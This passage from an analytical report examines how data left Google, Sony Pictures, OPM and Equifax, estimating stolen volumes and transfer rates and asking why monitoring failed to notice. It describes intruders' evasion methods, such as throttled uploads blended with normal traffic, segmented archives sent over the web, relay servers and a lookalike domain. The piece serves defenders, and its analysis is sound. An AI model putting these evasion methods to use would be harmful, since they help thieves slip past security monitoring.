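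Google discovered the larger theft through information from outside its network. On about 29 December, three days after Ding had resigned, it learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. This was 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last of that series. Google cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January and his cloud accounts a week later, and found the files.

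Google's logs were therefore good enough to reconstruct the theft, unlike the CIA's, but Google did not search them until three weeks after it interviewed Ding. The Department of Justice said that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement on 8 December. If Google had searched his history as soon as it caught the smaller upload, it might have found the earlier files before he made that second copy. By the test used for the other cases, Google noticed the December upload but did not notice the main theft while it was happening.

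In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of sufficient evidence of either, but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned what Ding meant to do with the files and did not change the account of how he took them.

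Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge said that the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the offence. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his conviction for stealing trade secrets.

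## Sony Pictures, 2014

The thieves who broke into Sony Pictures Entertainment revealed themselves by wiping about half of its computers. They claimed to have taken 100 TB of data, about fifteen times as much as APT1's largest known theft. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and the published files with size estimates total less than 1% of it.

### From the first email to the attack of 24 November

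*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), which an FBI agent wrote to support charges against the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok, contains the most detailed public timeline. In early September 2014, the intruders were researching Sony Pictures online, along with the actors in *The Interview*, the studio's comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. On 22 September, someone using a North Korean internet address scanned one of Sony's web servers.

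Three days later, a Sony employee received an email with a link to what looked like advertising videos. The file was really a program that connected to five internet addresses and could carry out commands sent from them. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony's systems contacted one of these addresses, in China, seven times. Shields concluded that this email was probably how the group got in.

The intruders also stole a system administrator's login details, which let them move freely through the network. According to a New York Times article preserved in the Department of Defense's *NY Times piece on Sony* (2015), investigators concluded that the group spent more than two months, from mid-September to mid-November, mapping the network, identifying critical files and planning the destruction. In other accounts, US investigators believed the group spent at least two months copying files.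 Mapping a network sends out very little data, so if the first account is right, the transfer window may have been much shorter than two months.

On 21 November, senior employees received an email that demanded money but did not mention stolen files. On the morning of 24 November, staff who logged in heard the sound of gunfire and saw a threatening message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. Elkind (2015) reported in *Sony Pictures* that within an hour, the group's software had erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers. The group's message claimed to have "all your internal data" and linked to long lists of files from hundreds of servers. Sony confirmed that the lists matched its own files. The match proved that the group had reached the servers, but not that it had copied everything on them.

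The attack also destroyed much of the evidence. The software overwrote the index that records where each file sits on a disk, which made it impossible to reconstruct everything the intruders had done. However, Shields wrote that connection logs made it "apparent" when the data had left, though he did not give the dates or the number of bytes, or say whose logs they were.

### What the group published and what it claimed

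Over the next three weeks, the group put nine batches of confidential files on public file-sharing sites. The files included executives' emails, salary lists and more than 47,000 Social Security numbers. Five films, four of them unreleased, also appeared on piracy sites. Flashpoint's *A breakdown and analysis of the December 2014 Sony hack* (2014) dates the first film leaks to 26 November, two days after the attack.

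The group used the releases to pressure Sony. On 8 December it posted 20 links to stolen data with a demand that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism". On 16 December it threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, and it released more data the next day. Sony cancelled the film's Christmas release, then reversed its decision and released it online and in a few hundred cinemas. The group never leaked *The Interview*, although one of the servers it wiped held a copy. Because the group wanted to keep the film from being seen, its failure to leak it is weak evidence about how much data it had copied.

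*Trove of Sony financial data, passwords, movies leaked online* (Ward-Bailey, 2014) reported that the group had published more than 40 GB by 4 December. There appears to be no authoritative total for all nine batches. The website Gotnews examined the released files and reported that someone had copied at least 182 GB of them on the night of 21 November. If that is right, the published total was at least 182 GB.

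Two much larger figures circulated in the press. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, put the volume of stolen data at "up to 11 TB" soon after the attack but gave no source. The attackers claimed to have stolen 100 TB. iTnews' *Sony hack* gave the size of the leak as "well over a 100 terabytes", which confused what the attackers claimed to have stolen with what they had released.

The table compares the four figures and the average rate each would require over two possible transfer windows.

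| Volume | Origin | Kind of figure | Rate over 60 days | Rate over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TB | The attackers | Claimed | 154 Mbit/s | 25 Mbit/s |
| Up to 11 TB | Early press reports, including Kaspersky's | Unknown origin | 17 Mbit/s | 2.8 Mbit/s |
| At least 182 GB | Gotnews' analysis of released files | Published, if the analysis is right | 0.28 Mbit/s | 0.05 Mbit/s |
| More than 40 GB | Ward-Bailey's count on 4 December | Published, partial | 0.06 Mbit/s | 0.01 Mbit/s |

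### Could 100 TB have left unnoticed?

If the email of 25 September gave the group its first access, it had about 60 days before the attack. Sending 100 TB in that time would have required

8 × 100 × 10¹² bits ÷ 5.18 million seconds ≈ 154 Mbit/s

day and night, or about 1.7 TB a day. If the group spent the first six weeks mapping the network and copied everything in the last two, the rate would have been about 660 Mbit/s.

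A purported member of the group claimed that it had been inside for at least a year. A year would reduce the rate to 25 Mbit/s, or 274 GB a day. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Shields's timeline, in which the group was still trying to trick Sony employees into opening emailed malicious links in September and October 2014. Intruders sometimes send such emails to gain extra footholds, so the timeline doesn't rule out earlier access.

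Sony's normal outbound traffic is not public. The closest comparison is the network that Marchetti and colleagues studied, which had slightly more machines than Sony's 8,350 or so and carried about 600 Mbit/s in business hours. A theft at 154 Mbit/s would have equalled about a quarter of that traffic, and a larger share at night. At 25 Mbit/s, it would have equalled about 4%, which would be easy to miss.

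A film studio probably sends out much more data than an ordinary office of the same size, because it delivers footage to effects companies and finished films to distributors. At the hypothetical site in the first section, which sends 40 TB a day, the faster theft would raise the chance of at least one alarm in 60 days from 8% to about 26%. The slower theft would raise the chance over a year only from 39% to 46%, so an analyst would have little reason to think an alarm was more than noise. However, 40 TB a day is a constant 3.7 gigabits per second, a very heavy load for a company with 7,000 employees.

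A studio's total traffic could therefore have hidden 25 Mbit/s fairly easily, but could have hidden 154 Mbit/s only if that traffic was unusually heavy. Sony would have had a better chance of noticing either rate by measuring each machine's uploads separately. The busiest machine that Marchetti and colleagues observed uploaded 47 GB in a day, and the faster theft would have sent 35 times as much a day. The thieves might have avoided suspicion by sending the data from servers that normally delivered films, but a personnel or finance server sending that much would have stood out.

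The attackers' claim of 100 TB is therefore physically possible. The studio could also have held that much data, since it averages only 64 GB per server. But no independent evidence supports the claim, and the group had an obvious interest in frightening Sony. A theft of 182 GB over 60 days would have added only 3 GB a day, which hardly any alarm on total traffic would catch.

### Sony's monitoring

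There is no public record of an alarm about outbound data. Sony learned of the theft from the thieves' message, so by the test used throughout these cases, it did not notice the data leaving. *The Hacking of Sony Pictures* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers audit from earlier in 2014, which found that studio employees, rather than the corporate security team, were monitoring a firewall and 100 computers. An alarm from one of those machines might not have reached anyone trained to recognise a theft.

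The studio also kept sensitive and less sensitive data on the same servers, so an intruder with an administrator's password could reach nearly everything. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the intruders then limited the speed of their uploads, which blended in with the studio's ordinary media transfers for months until the group had terabytes. This plausibly explains why no alarm was raised, but they cite no source for it. If the group first got in on 25 September, the uploads lasted two months at most.

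A simpler explanation is that nobody was watching for unusual traffic. Fortra, a security software company, polled experts after the attack, and they generally agreed that the vast majority of companies had no system to detect unusual traffic, even in enormous volumes. Asked how a remote thief might take 100 TB, one replied, "Start transfer. Wait." The experts are anonymous and Fortra has a commercial interest in their answers, but their opinion fits what Mandiant found at APT1's victims. If the connection logs that Shields mentioned were Sony's own, the studio already had some of the information needed to detect the theft automatically.

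American intelligence agencies missed the theft too. The NSA had broken into North Korean networks years earlier and should have been able to see the first malicious emails sent to Sony, two American officials told the Times. But the emails did not look unusual, and the officials recognised their importance only after the attack.

### The insider theory

Some security researchers argued that the data must have left the building on a physical device, with two main arguments, one about speed and one about volume.

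Gotnews analyzed the times recorded on the leaked files and concluded that someone had copied the 182 GB at the speed of USB 2.0, a common standard for connecting external drives, as Schneier (2014) reported in *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack*. One reader put this speed at about 500 Mbit/s, so the copy would have taken about 49 minutes. Few internet connections could sustain that rate to a distant server, so the analysis suggested that someone at Sony had plugged in a drive.

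Readers of Schneier's blog raised the strong objection that the times might record a copy between machines inside Sony's network, which a remote intruder would make when staging the data. Many ordinary combinations of disks and network links also run at about that speed. The Gotnews analysis itself allowed that hackers who already had the files might have made a local copy that night to prepare them for release. Another reader replied that an ordinary local copy would not change the particular timestamp Gotnews had used. Even so, a timestamp can show at most how fast someone made one copy, not where the files went next. Schneier, who had been sceptical of the insider theory but thought the new evidence pointed towards it, added a note that many readers doubted the USB claim.

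The argument from volume was that nobody could send 100 TB over the internet quickly without being noticed. Softpedia's *Mandiant keeps quiet, FBI investigation continues* (2014) replies that the breach began well before the attack of 24 November. The argument also depends on the attackers' unverified figure. Carrying out 100 TB on drives would also have been hard, since copying it at 500 Mbit/s would take more than 18 days of continuous work and fill 25 drives of 4 TB each.

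The security company Norse proposed a specific suspect, a former employee who had lost their job in the spring 2014 layoffs and might have worked with activists opposed to Sony's stance on piracy. Its researchers relied partly on leaked personnel files and activity on underground forums. By Norse's account, physical security at the studio was poor. When four Norse employees came to pitch their services on 3 November, they waited alone for about 15 minutes in an unlocked security office where, they told Elkind, the computers were logged in. This shows that an insider could have stolen data, but it does not establish that one did.

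The evidence that the files were stolen over a network is more direct. *Sony saga blends foreign intrigue* (2014) reports that the FBI found North Korean internet addresses communicating with the computers that collected the stolen files. Together with the malicious email and the administrator's stolen login, this can explain the theft without an insider, though someone inside could still have helped.

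### The dispute over who did it

The FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014. North Korea denied responsibility, though a government spokesman said the attack might be a "righteous deed" by the country's supporters. Many security experts doubted the FBI's conclusion, because attackers can reuse other groups' code and route their connections through other countries. Taia Global, a security company, analysed the grammatical errors in the attackers' messages and thought they were most likely Russian speakers. But the messages were short, and the attackers could have imitated a Russian speaker's mistakes.

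Later investigations strengthened the case against North Korea. Fortune's *This is the closest anyone's gotten to finding the Sony hackers* (2016) reports that a study led by the security company Novetta found the same hackers had been active since at least 2009 and linked them to attacks in South Korea. Novetta did not identify the hackers.

The FBI's 2018 complaint added evidence that would be much harder to fake. Investigators obtained about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. They found that accounts used to send malicious links to people connected with *The Interview* shared devices and recovery addresses with accounts used in other attacks. Some of these accounts were linked to ones Park had used at Chosun Expo, which the FBI described as a front company for the North Korean government. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges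 against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018) called the 172-page complaint unusually detailed.

In December 2020, a Department of Justice indictment charged Park and two other men as members of North Korea's military intelligence agency. It did not give a volume for the Sony theft either. The public evidence for North Korean responsibility is now much stronger than it was in 2014, but no court has tested it at trial. Park remains on the FBI's wanted list, and North Korea denies that he exists.

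## The Office of Personnel Management, 2014-2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it also ran the background checks for most federal security clearances. Two intruders broke into its network, and OPM learned of one in March 2014 because somebody saw data leaving. The other stole files on more than 21 million people and went unnoticed until April 2015. Investigators have dated each of these thefts, in one case to a single day, but nobody has published how many bytes were taken in any of them.

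### What the agency held

Applicants for a security clearance fill in a form called the SF-86, which is 127 pages long according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The investigation files covered applicants' relatives and foreign contacts. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that the files often recorded treatment for mental health conditions, illegal drug use and gambling debts. A foreign intelligence service could use these files to find people to recruit or blackmail.

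The files could also expose CIA officers, who were not in them because the CIA carried out its own background checks. An American diplomat with no record at OPM might well be a CIA officer. American officials suspected China of the theft, and the Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing, mainly because they could be identified this way.

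### The intruder OPM watched

The main public account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff after a year of investigation. The staff called the intruders Hacker X1 and Hacker X2 and concluded that the two were probably connected and possibly coordinated.

On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) team that responds to cyber attacks, told OPM that data was leaving its network. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, a DHS team had noticed suspicious streams of data going out between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., and the government's intrusion detection system, Einstein, had detected the theft. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* and a case study by the ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies, credit an unnamed third party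 with the discovery. Both accounts could be true if DHS checked an outsider's tip against its own records.

In either case, someone noticed the data leaving, unlike in most of the thefts described so far. The time of day seems to have helped, as it did in Canale's simulation. No public account gives the size of the streams.

After noticing the theft, OPM let the intruder stay for two months to study the intruder's methods with help from the FBI and the NSA. According to the committee's timeline, while OPM was already responding, the intruder took documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness told the committee that some of these documents might contain account names, machine names and network addresses. Such files would have been small but very useful to anyone planning a larger theft.

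OPM acted when the intruder began installing keystroke-logging software on database administrators' computers. On 27 May 2014, in an operation called the "Big Bang", OPM reset administrators' accounts, replaced compromised users' accounts and took the affected machines offline. This removed the intruder OPM had been watching.

### The intruder OPM missed

Twenty days earlier, on 7 May, someone had logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. The intruder installed malware and a backdoor, which survived the Big Bang because OPM did not know about them. Dark Reading (2016) reported that by 23 June the intruder had reached the mainframe that held the background files.

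The most precise dates for what followed come from an official timeline that investigators prepared in July 2015, which the trade publication FCW obtained. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* dates the start of the main theft to 3 July 2014. In October the intruder moved into a Department of the Interior data centre that held OPM's personnel records, and in December stole those records.

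| Material | When it left | Count | Time from transfer to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-investigation files | 3 July to August 2014 | 21.5 million people | About eight months |
| Personnel records | 15 December 2014 | 4.2 million people | 121 days |
| Fingerprints | On or around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million people | About 20 days |

The intruder had access for 343 days before OPM noticed, from 7 May 2014 to 15 April 2015. Even if the first transfer lasted until the end of August, and assuming the fingerprints were taken in a day, the intruder was removing data on only about 62 of those days. If OPM had discovered the intrusion in November 2014, it would have saved the personnel records and the fingerprints but not the background files.

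The access may have begun earlier. The committee's timeline puts the first activity associated with this theft in December 2013, and the first known access by any intruder in July 2012. Investigators found the 2012 date only through malware they discovered in 2015.

On 11 July 2014, after newspapers had reported the earlier intrusion, OPM (2014) announced that neither it nor US-CERT had identified any loss of personal information. By then, attackers had been taking the background files for eight days. The statement may have been an honest account of what officials knew, but a victim's early assurance is weak evidence when the victim cannot see its own network traffic.

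### Why nobody knows how many bytes left

The committee's staff wrote that because of security gaps and inadequate logging, "the country will never know with complete certainty" which documents the attackers took. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that OPM began logging traffic in and out of the background-check system only in March 2014. A committee staffer estimated that OPM lacked visibility for about 17 months from July 2012, but the gap is 20 months if counted to the start of that logging.

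The contractors also lacked logs. Nextgov's *Hacked OPM and Background Check Contractors Lacked Logs, DHS Says* (2015) reports that US-CERT's director, Ann Barron-DiCamillo, told a hearing that missing logs had prevented her team from working out how intruders entered either KeyPoint or USIS, another background-check company. KeyPoint's chief executive testified that he had seen no evidence connecting the break-ins at KeyPoint and OPM. A committee aide replied that there was no evidence because KeyPoint had never set up logs. How the intruder obtained the KeyPoint login is still unknown.

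Barron-DiCamillo said that a network produces millions of flow records a day and that keeping them takes "quite a bit of storage". Storage is a weak excuse for an agency of OPM's size. OPM later installed security software on 13,000 machines. At the rate per machine that Marchetti and colleagues measured, a year of flow records for all of them would take up about 0.8 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The tools and analysts needed to use the records would have cost much more than the storage.

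Missing logs are probably not the whole explanation, because some flow records survived. Four months after the theft of 15 December, US-CERT found signs of it in stored records. Investigators may therefore know roughly how much data left that day, though no public account gives the amount.

The counts of people affected do not show how much data was taken. In June 2015, reports said the theft of background files affected about 18 million people. OPM said that figure came from the number of Social Security numbers in the database, so it measures what the intruder could reach rather than what was seen leaving. The later total of 21.5 million consists of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and others in their households. It overlaps heavily with the 4.2 million personnel records, since the usual combined total is about 22 million. The fingerprint count rose from 1.1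 million to 5.6 million during the investigation.

Estimating the size of the theft in bytes requires a guess about how much data OPM held on each person. The background files would total 215 GB at 10 kilobytes a person, or 2.15 TB at 100 kilobytes. If the transfer lasted 30 to 60 days, the average rate would be between about 0.3 and 7 Mbit/s, which would be easy to miss in a large agency's total traffic.

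The size of the fingerprint data is harder to estimate. If the intruder took compressed images at 500 kilobytes a set, the total would be 2.8 TB, and sending it in one day would require about 260 Mbit/s. If the intruder took only templates, the short numerical descriptions that computers use for matching, at 5 kilobytes a set, the total would be 28 GB and the rate 2.6 Mbit/s. Both set sizes are assumptions, and the hundredfold difference between them is a good reason not to give a single figure for this theft.

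### The domain registered to Captain America

On 15 April 2015, OPM's security staff found an unfamiliar certificate, a digital credential that websites use to set up encrypted connections. Malware on OPM's network was using it to communicate with opmsecurity.org, a domain the agency did not own. Someone had registered the domain a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego.

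Brendan Saulsbury, a contractor's engineer on the security team, told congressional staff that two servers had been "beaconing", or contacting an outside machine for instructions. The program responsible was disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software. OPM did not use McAfee, so Saulsbury was certain it was malware.

The clue was therefore the destination and the certificate, rather than the number of bytes. The people who did the work described a certificate and beacons, which are usually tiny. CBS News does describe a contractor tracing "the flow of stolen material" to the address, which could suggest that someone had spotted a large transfer, but the last known theft had taken place about three weeks before the discovery. According to the committee's timeline, the domain's last beacon was in March, so the staff may have been examining recorded traffic.

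A person skimming a list of destinations could easily have overlooked opmsecurity.org. ThreatConnect, a security company, suspected that the attackers had chosen this name and a similar one to imitate a real OPM training site hosted outside the agency. Checking destinations against a list of domains that OPM actually used would have been more reliable, since a domain that only looked legitimate would not have been on the list.

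OPM found the connection with a tool for decrypting traffic that it had installed in December 2014, but the fingerprints were stolen between the installation and the discovery. Einstein relied on signatures of known threats and had none for this malware. After OPM supplied details of the intrusion, US-CERT loaded them into Einstein and within two days found that the personnel records were at risk too. The search of old flow records that revealed the December theft came six days later.

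### OPM staff, Cylance or CyTech

In June 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a small security company, CyTech, had discovered the breach while demonstrating its product at OPM. CyTech gave the demonstration on 21 April, and its scan did find malware disguised as McAfee files. The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee passed the claim to the Oversight Committee but said they had not verified it.

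In a 2016 letter, Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, rejected the claim after staff had interviewed people on all sides. According to US-CERT's reports and testimony from OPM's security staff, OPM made the discovery on 15 or 16 April, five or six days before the demonstration. CyTech had found the same malware as OPM. The Republican chairman, Jason Chaffetz, declined to sign the letter, but his committee's timeline also credits the discovery to a contractor on OPM's own security team and dates it to 15 April.

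Another company, Cylance, had a stronger claim to some of the credit. OPM already owned one of its tools and used it to identify the malware after the suspicious connection was discovered. In an email on 17 April, OPM's head of security operations, Jeff Wagner, wrote that Cylance was coming to help because its tool had found the malware. OPM then installed a more powerful Cylance product across its network. Cylance's president told Dark Reading that this product found more than 2,000 pieces of malware.

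The records of the demonstration are incomplete because OPM returned CyTech's device with its contents erased. The House Oversight Committee was investigating at the time, and its staff complained that a preservation order was in force. The erasure was a serious lapse, but it adds little support to CyTech's claim, because Wagner's email and US-CERT's reports do not depend on what was on the device.

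### Whether OPM could have prevented the theft

The committee's Republicans concluded that the theft was preventable, mainly because OPM had not enforced two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a card, as well as a password. The government had long required it, but 99% of OPM's users could still log in with a password alone. The staff blamed a "failure of culture and leadership, not technology". In 2015 OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity, the least of the 24 agencies in the report.

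Two-factor authentication would probably have blocked the login of 7 May 2014, since a stolen password would not have been enough. The case that it would have stopped the later thefts is weaker. Andy Ozment of DHS testified at a Senate hearing in June 2015 that two-factor authentication had halted the intruder's access in January 2015. Yet fingerprint data was still stolen in March, perhaps through malware that was already inside and did not need to log in. The evidence supports the committee's more careful statement, that better security could have "significantly delayed" or reduced the theft, better than the claim that it would have prevented it.

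According to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016), OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, disagreed with many aspects of the report and said it did "not fully reflect where this agency stands today". All users now needed a second proof of identity, and the agency had centralised its security staff. It had also installed a system to stop Social Security numbers from leaving the agency without permission, though a thief could get round it by encrypting them first.

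The committee's Democrats objected that the report contained too little about contractors, whose stolen credentials the intruder had used to get in. In House Oversight Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), Cummings also defended Donna Seymour, the chief information officer, who had resigned that February under pressure from Chaffetz. He argued that OPM had found the intruder with tools she had deployed, when nobody else had, including the intelligence agencies. This is a fair defence of her purchases, but it does not address the criticism that OPM was slow to use stronger tools after March 2014.

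OPM's logging problems persisted into November 2025, when its Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency had written policies on data exfiltration but had not applied them consistently to its security logs. OPM was also still not sending logs to its central monitoring system for use in investigations.

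## Equifax, 2017

In May 2017, thieves began copying personal details of about 146 million people from Equifax, one of the three largest credit reporting agencies in the United States. Equifax had a device that decrypted and inspected web traffic, but it had stopped working long before the theft began. An administrator repaired it on 29 July and saw signs of the intrusion the same day. Investigators reconstructed the theft in detail, but the main official accounts do not give its size in bytes.

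The fullest description of the thieves' methods is in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), an indictment of four alleged members of a Chinese military research institute. No court has tested the charges. The technical details closely match what Equifax officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for its report *Data Protection* (2018). The match is only modest corroboration, because both accounts probably rely on the same logs.

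### From the dispute portal to 48 other databases

The thieves got in through a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. The site used Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. On 7 March 2017 the Struts developers announced a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a server, and US-CERT issued a warning the next day. Equifax forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and left out the people who should have fixed the site. A week later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw but didn't find it on the site.

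On 10 March, before the theft began, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems, found that the portal was vulnerable and confirmed that they could run commands on it. Equifax said they took no data, and the GAO describes the later theft as a separate incident. If the same people were behind both, the dwell time was 141 days rather than the 76 usually given.

On 13 May the thieves used the flaw to install a web shell, a script that lets someone control a web server remotely. The same day, they listed the tables and columns in one database and sampled some of its records. They continued this reconnaissance for several weeks, counting records and reading them in small batches.

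The portal used three databases. The thieves found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 more databases unrelated to the portal. Because Equifax had not separated its databases, breaking into a fairly minor website gave the thieves access to much of the company's data.

The thieves ran about 9,000 queries and found personal data 265 times, or about 3% of the time, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018). They averaged about 118 queries a day over 76 days, and the GAO reported that the total was far more than normal operations would need. Equifax had no limit on how often an account could query a database. A limit, or an alarm on unusual numbers of queries, might have exposed the search before most of the data was taken.

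The connections themselves were another possible clue. A Shostack + Friends Blog post about the GAO's findings raises the question of whether anyone would have detected the extra connections, which encryption does not hide. Flow records from inside the network could have shown the portal's server contacting dozens of databases it did not normally use, but someone would first have had to establish which connections were normal.

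### How the files left

The indictment describes one theft, on 6 July, from start to finish. Someone logged in to a server in Switzerland, connected from there to Equifax and queried a database for Social Security numbers, full names and addresses. The thieves saved the results to files, compressed them into an archive and copied it to another directory. They then downloaded the archive and deleted it from Equifax's network.

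Four days later, one of the thieves made an archive of 49 directories, cut it into segments of 600 MB and downloaded them to a server in the Netherlands using HTTP, the standard protocol of the web. At 10 Mbit/s, a modest speed for a company's internet connection, one segment takes

8 × 600 × 10⁶ bits ÷ (10 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 480 seconds

or eight minutes. At 100 Mbit/s it takes 48 seconds. Prosecutors wrote that the thieves split their files to download them faster and reduce the risk of detection. Small segments also mean that a broken connection spoils only one piece. A terabyte would fill 1,667 of these segments and take more than nine days of continuous transfer at 10 Mbit/s. Prosecutors did not give the number of segments in the July archive, so its size is unknown.

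Downloading by web request helped the thieves, because a public web server constantly sends data to new addresses. Checking destinations against an approved list would therefore have been of little use. Counting the bytes in each reply would have been more promising if the segments left through the portal, because an ordinary web page is a few megabytes at most and a 600 MB reply would be more than a hundred times larger.

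The thieves used about 34 servers in nearly twenty countries to hide their location. They got the servers outside China from resellers, which lease out computers they rent from other providers. They set at least one server to erase its logs daily. They also sent their commands through encrypted channels that Equifax's network already used, which made the traffic look more normal than a new connection would have.

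The disguise was incomplete, because most of the queries came directly from two internet addresses in China. Equifax's portal for disputing credit reports presumably had few regular users there, so thousands of requests from those addresses could have looked odd in flow records. On 10 July the thieves also made Equifax's network fetch a malicious file from a server in Taiwan. A web server that mainly answers requests rarely needs to download files from an unfamiliar machine abroad.

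### The expired certificate

When someone visits an encrypted website, the browser and the site agree on a secret key, and the site proves its identity with a digital certificate. To inspect the traffic, the site's owner can put a device in front of the web server and give it the site's certificate and matching private key. The device decrypts each request and passes the readable text to an intrusion detection system.

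Someone has to replace the inspection device's certificate before it expires. Otherwise, the device may block encrypted traffic, which makes the website unusable, or let it through unread. Equifax's device let it through, so the portal kept working and visitors had no reason to complain, but the intrusion detection system could no longer read encrypted requests, including the thieves'.

Someone at Equifax had noticed the problem almost four months before the thieves got in. Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) quotes a warning of 20 January 2017, from an internal list of vulnerabilities, that inspection devices were "missing certificates" and that this limited the company's view of web attacks. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, so the fault at the portal was part of a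 much wider failure to keep track of certificates.

The lack of alerts should also have been a warning. Tech Monitor's *Equifax Security Failures* cites security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that 67 of Equifax's web applications could not have produced any intrusion alerts for almost two years. He argued that a company that gets no alerts needs a process to detect and fix this. One such process is to regularly send a harmless imitation of an attack through each device.

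Official accounts differ on how long the device was out of action. The GAO wrote that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, which points to July 2016. The committee said the device was inactive for 19 months, which points to the end of December 2015 if it counted back from the repair. The choice of end date may explain part of the difference, but ten months before the breach is about twelve and a half months before the repair, so the two accounts would still be six and a half months apart.

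The sources do not explain the rest of the gap. The two figures may refer to different certificates, since so many had expired. The GAO attributed its figure to Equifax's officials and did not independently verify the company's security controls. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the committee's Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees. This gives the longer figure somewhat better support, though Equifax complained of "significant inaccuracies" in the committee's report, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). On either figure, the device could not read encrypted traffic from the first theft until the repair.

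### Discovery on 29 July

A network administrator found the fault during routine checks on 29 July and renewed the certificate. Once the device was reading traffic again, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, including system commands not part of normal operations. Equifax blocked several of the internet addresses sending them.

Blocking those addresses did not end the attack. The group had 34 servers and could easily switch to an address that Equifax had not blocked. Equifax's security staff saw more suspicious activity on 30 July and took the portal offline. Prosecutors allege that one of the defendants used a server in Singapore that day to reach a web shell on Equifax's network, and that the theft of data continued until about then.

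Equifax noticed the thieves on the day it restored the device, after they had been active undetected for about 76 days. This is close to an experiment on traffic inspection, since a sudden change in the thieves' behaviour would hardly explain the timing. At OPM, by contrast, staff found the malware about four months after installing a tool to decrypt traffic.

The Equifax result may make inspection look more effective than it usually is. An administrator who has just repaired a device is probably watching it more closely than an analyst would on an ordinary day. The thieves also got in through a flaw that had been public since March, so detection systems may already have had rules for recognising attacks on it. A group using an unknown flaw could have been harder to spot.

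The administrator recognised the thieves' commands, not the stolen records, so by the test used for the other cases, Equifax noticed the intrusion but not the data leaving. Inspecting the outgoing files would have been harder, because a rule that looks for Social Security numbers cannot find them in a compressed archive without unpacking it. If the thieves have also split the archive, the inspection system may need to collect several segments before it can unpack anything.

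Even so, a working device could have prevented the theft of most of the records. The thieves spent several weeks exploring the databases, and the bulk downloads for which prosecutors gave specific dates took place in July. If Equifax had recognised the commands in May, it could have closed the portal before those downloads began.

### Estimating the volume

Equifax had better evidence of what it had lost than OPM or the CIA had. The thieves deleted their archives but left the logs on the affected systems intact. These logs recorded the commands used to retrieve data, and Equifax used them to reconstruct the thieves' actions and identify the data they had compromised. The company may therefore know roughly how many bytes were stolen, but the published results give the number of people affected.

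Prosecutors said the thieves took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 145 million Americans. The stolen data also included driver's licence numbers for at least 10 million of them, credit card numbers and other details of about 200,000 people, and personal data on nearly a million people in Britain and Canada. The GAO counted at least 145.5 million American victims, which brings the total to about 146.5 million people when those abroad are included.

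A line of plain text with a person's name, address, birth date and Social Security number is roughly 100 bytes. Some records were probably longer, because on 7 July the thieves requested every column in a table. The estimates below use a low of 100 bytes a person and a high of 1,000, and assume that compression reduced the files to a quarter of their size. The last column below assumes that the thieves took all the data between 6 July, the date of the first complete download in the indictment, and 30 July.

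| Data per person | Before compression | After compression | Sending time at 10 Mbit/s | Daily average over 76 days | Daily average over 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 15 GB | 3.7 GB | 49 minutes | 48 MB | 153 MB |
| 1,000 bytes | 147 GB | 37 GB | 8 hours | 482 MB | 1.5 GB |

The true figure could lie outside these rough estimates. The thieves may have copied the same person's details from several databases. The portal also held documents people had uploaded to support their disputes, and scanned pages take up far more space than text. If the 49 directories contained 100,000 scans of 1 MB each, for example, they would have added 100 GB. Still, a total of several terabytes seems unlikely, because it would require more than 10 kilobytes of compressed data for each person.

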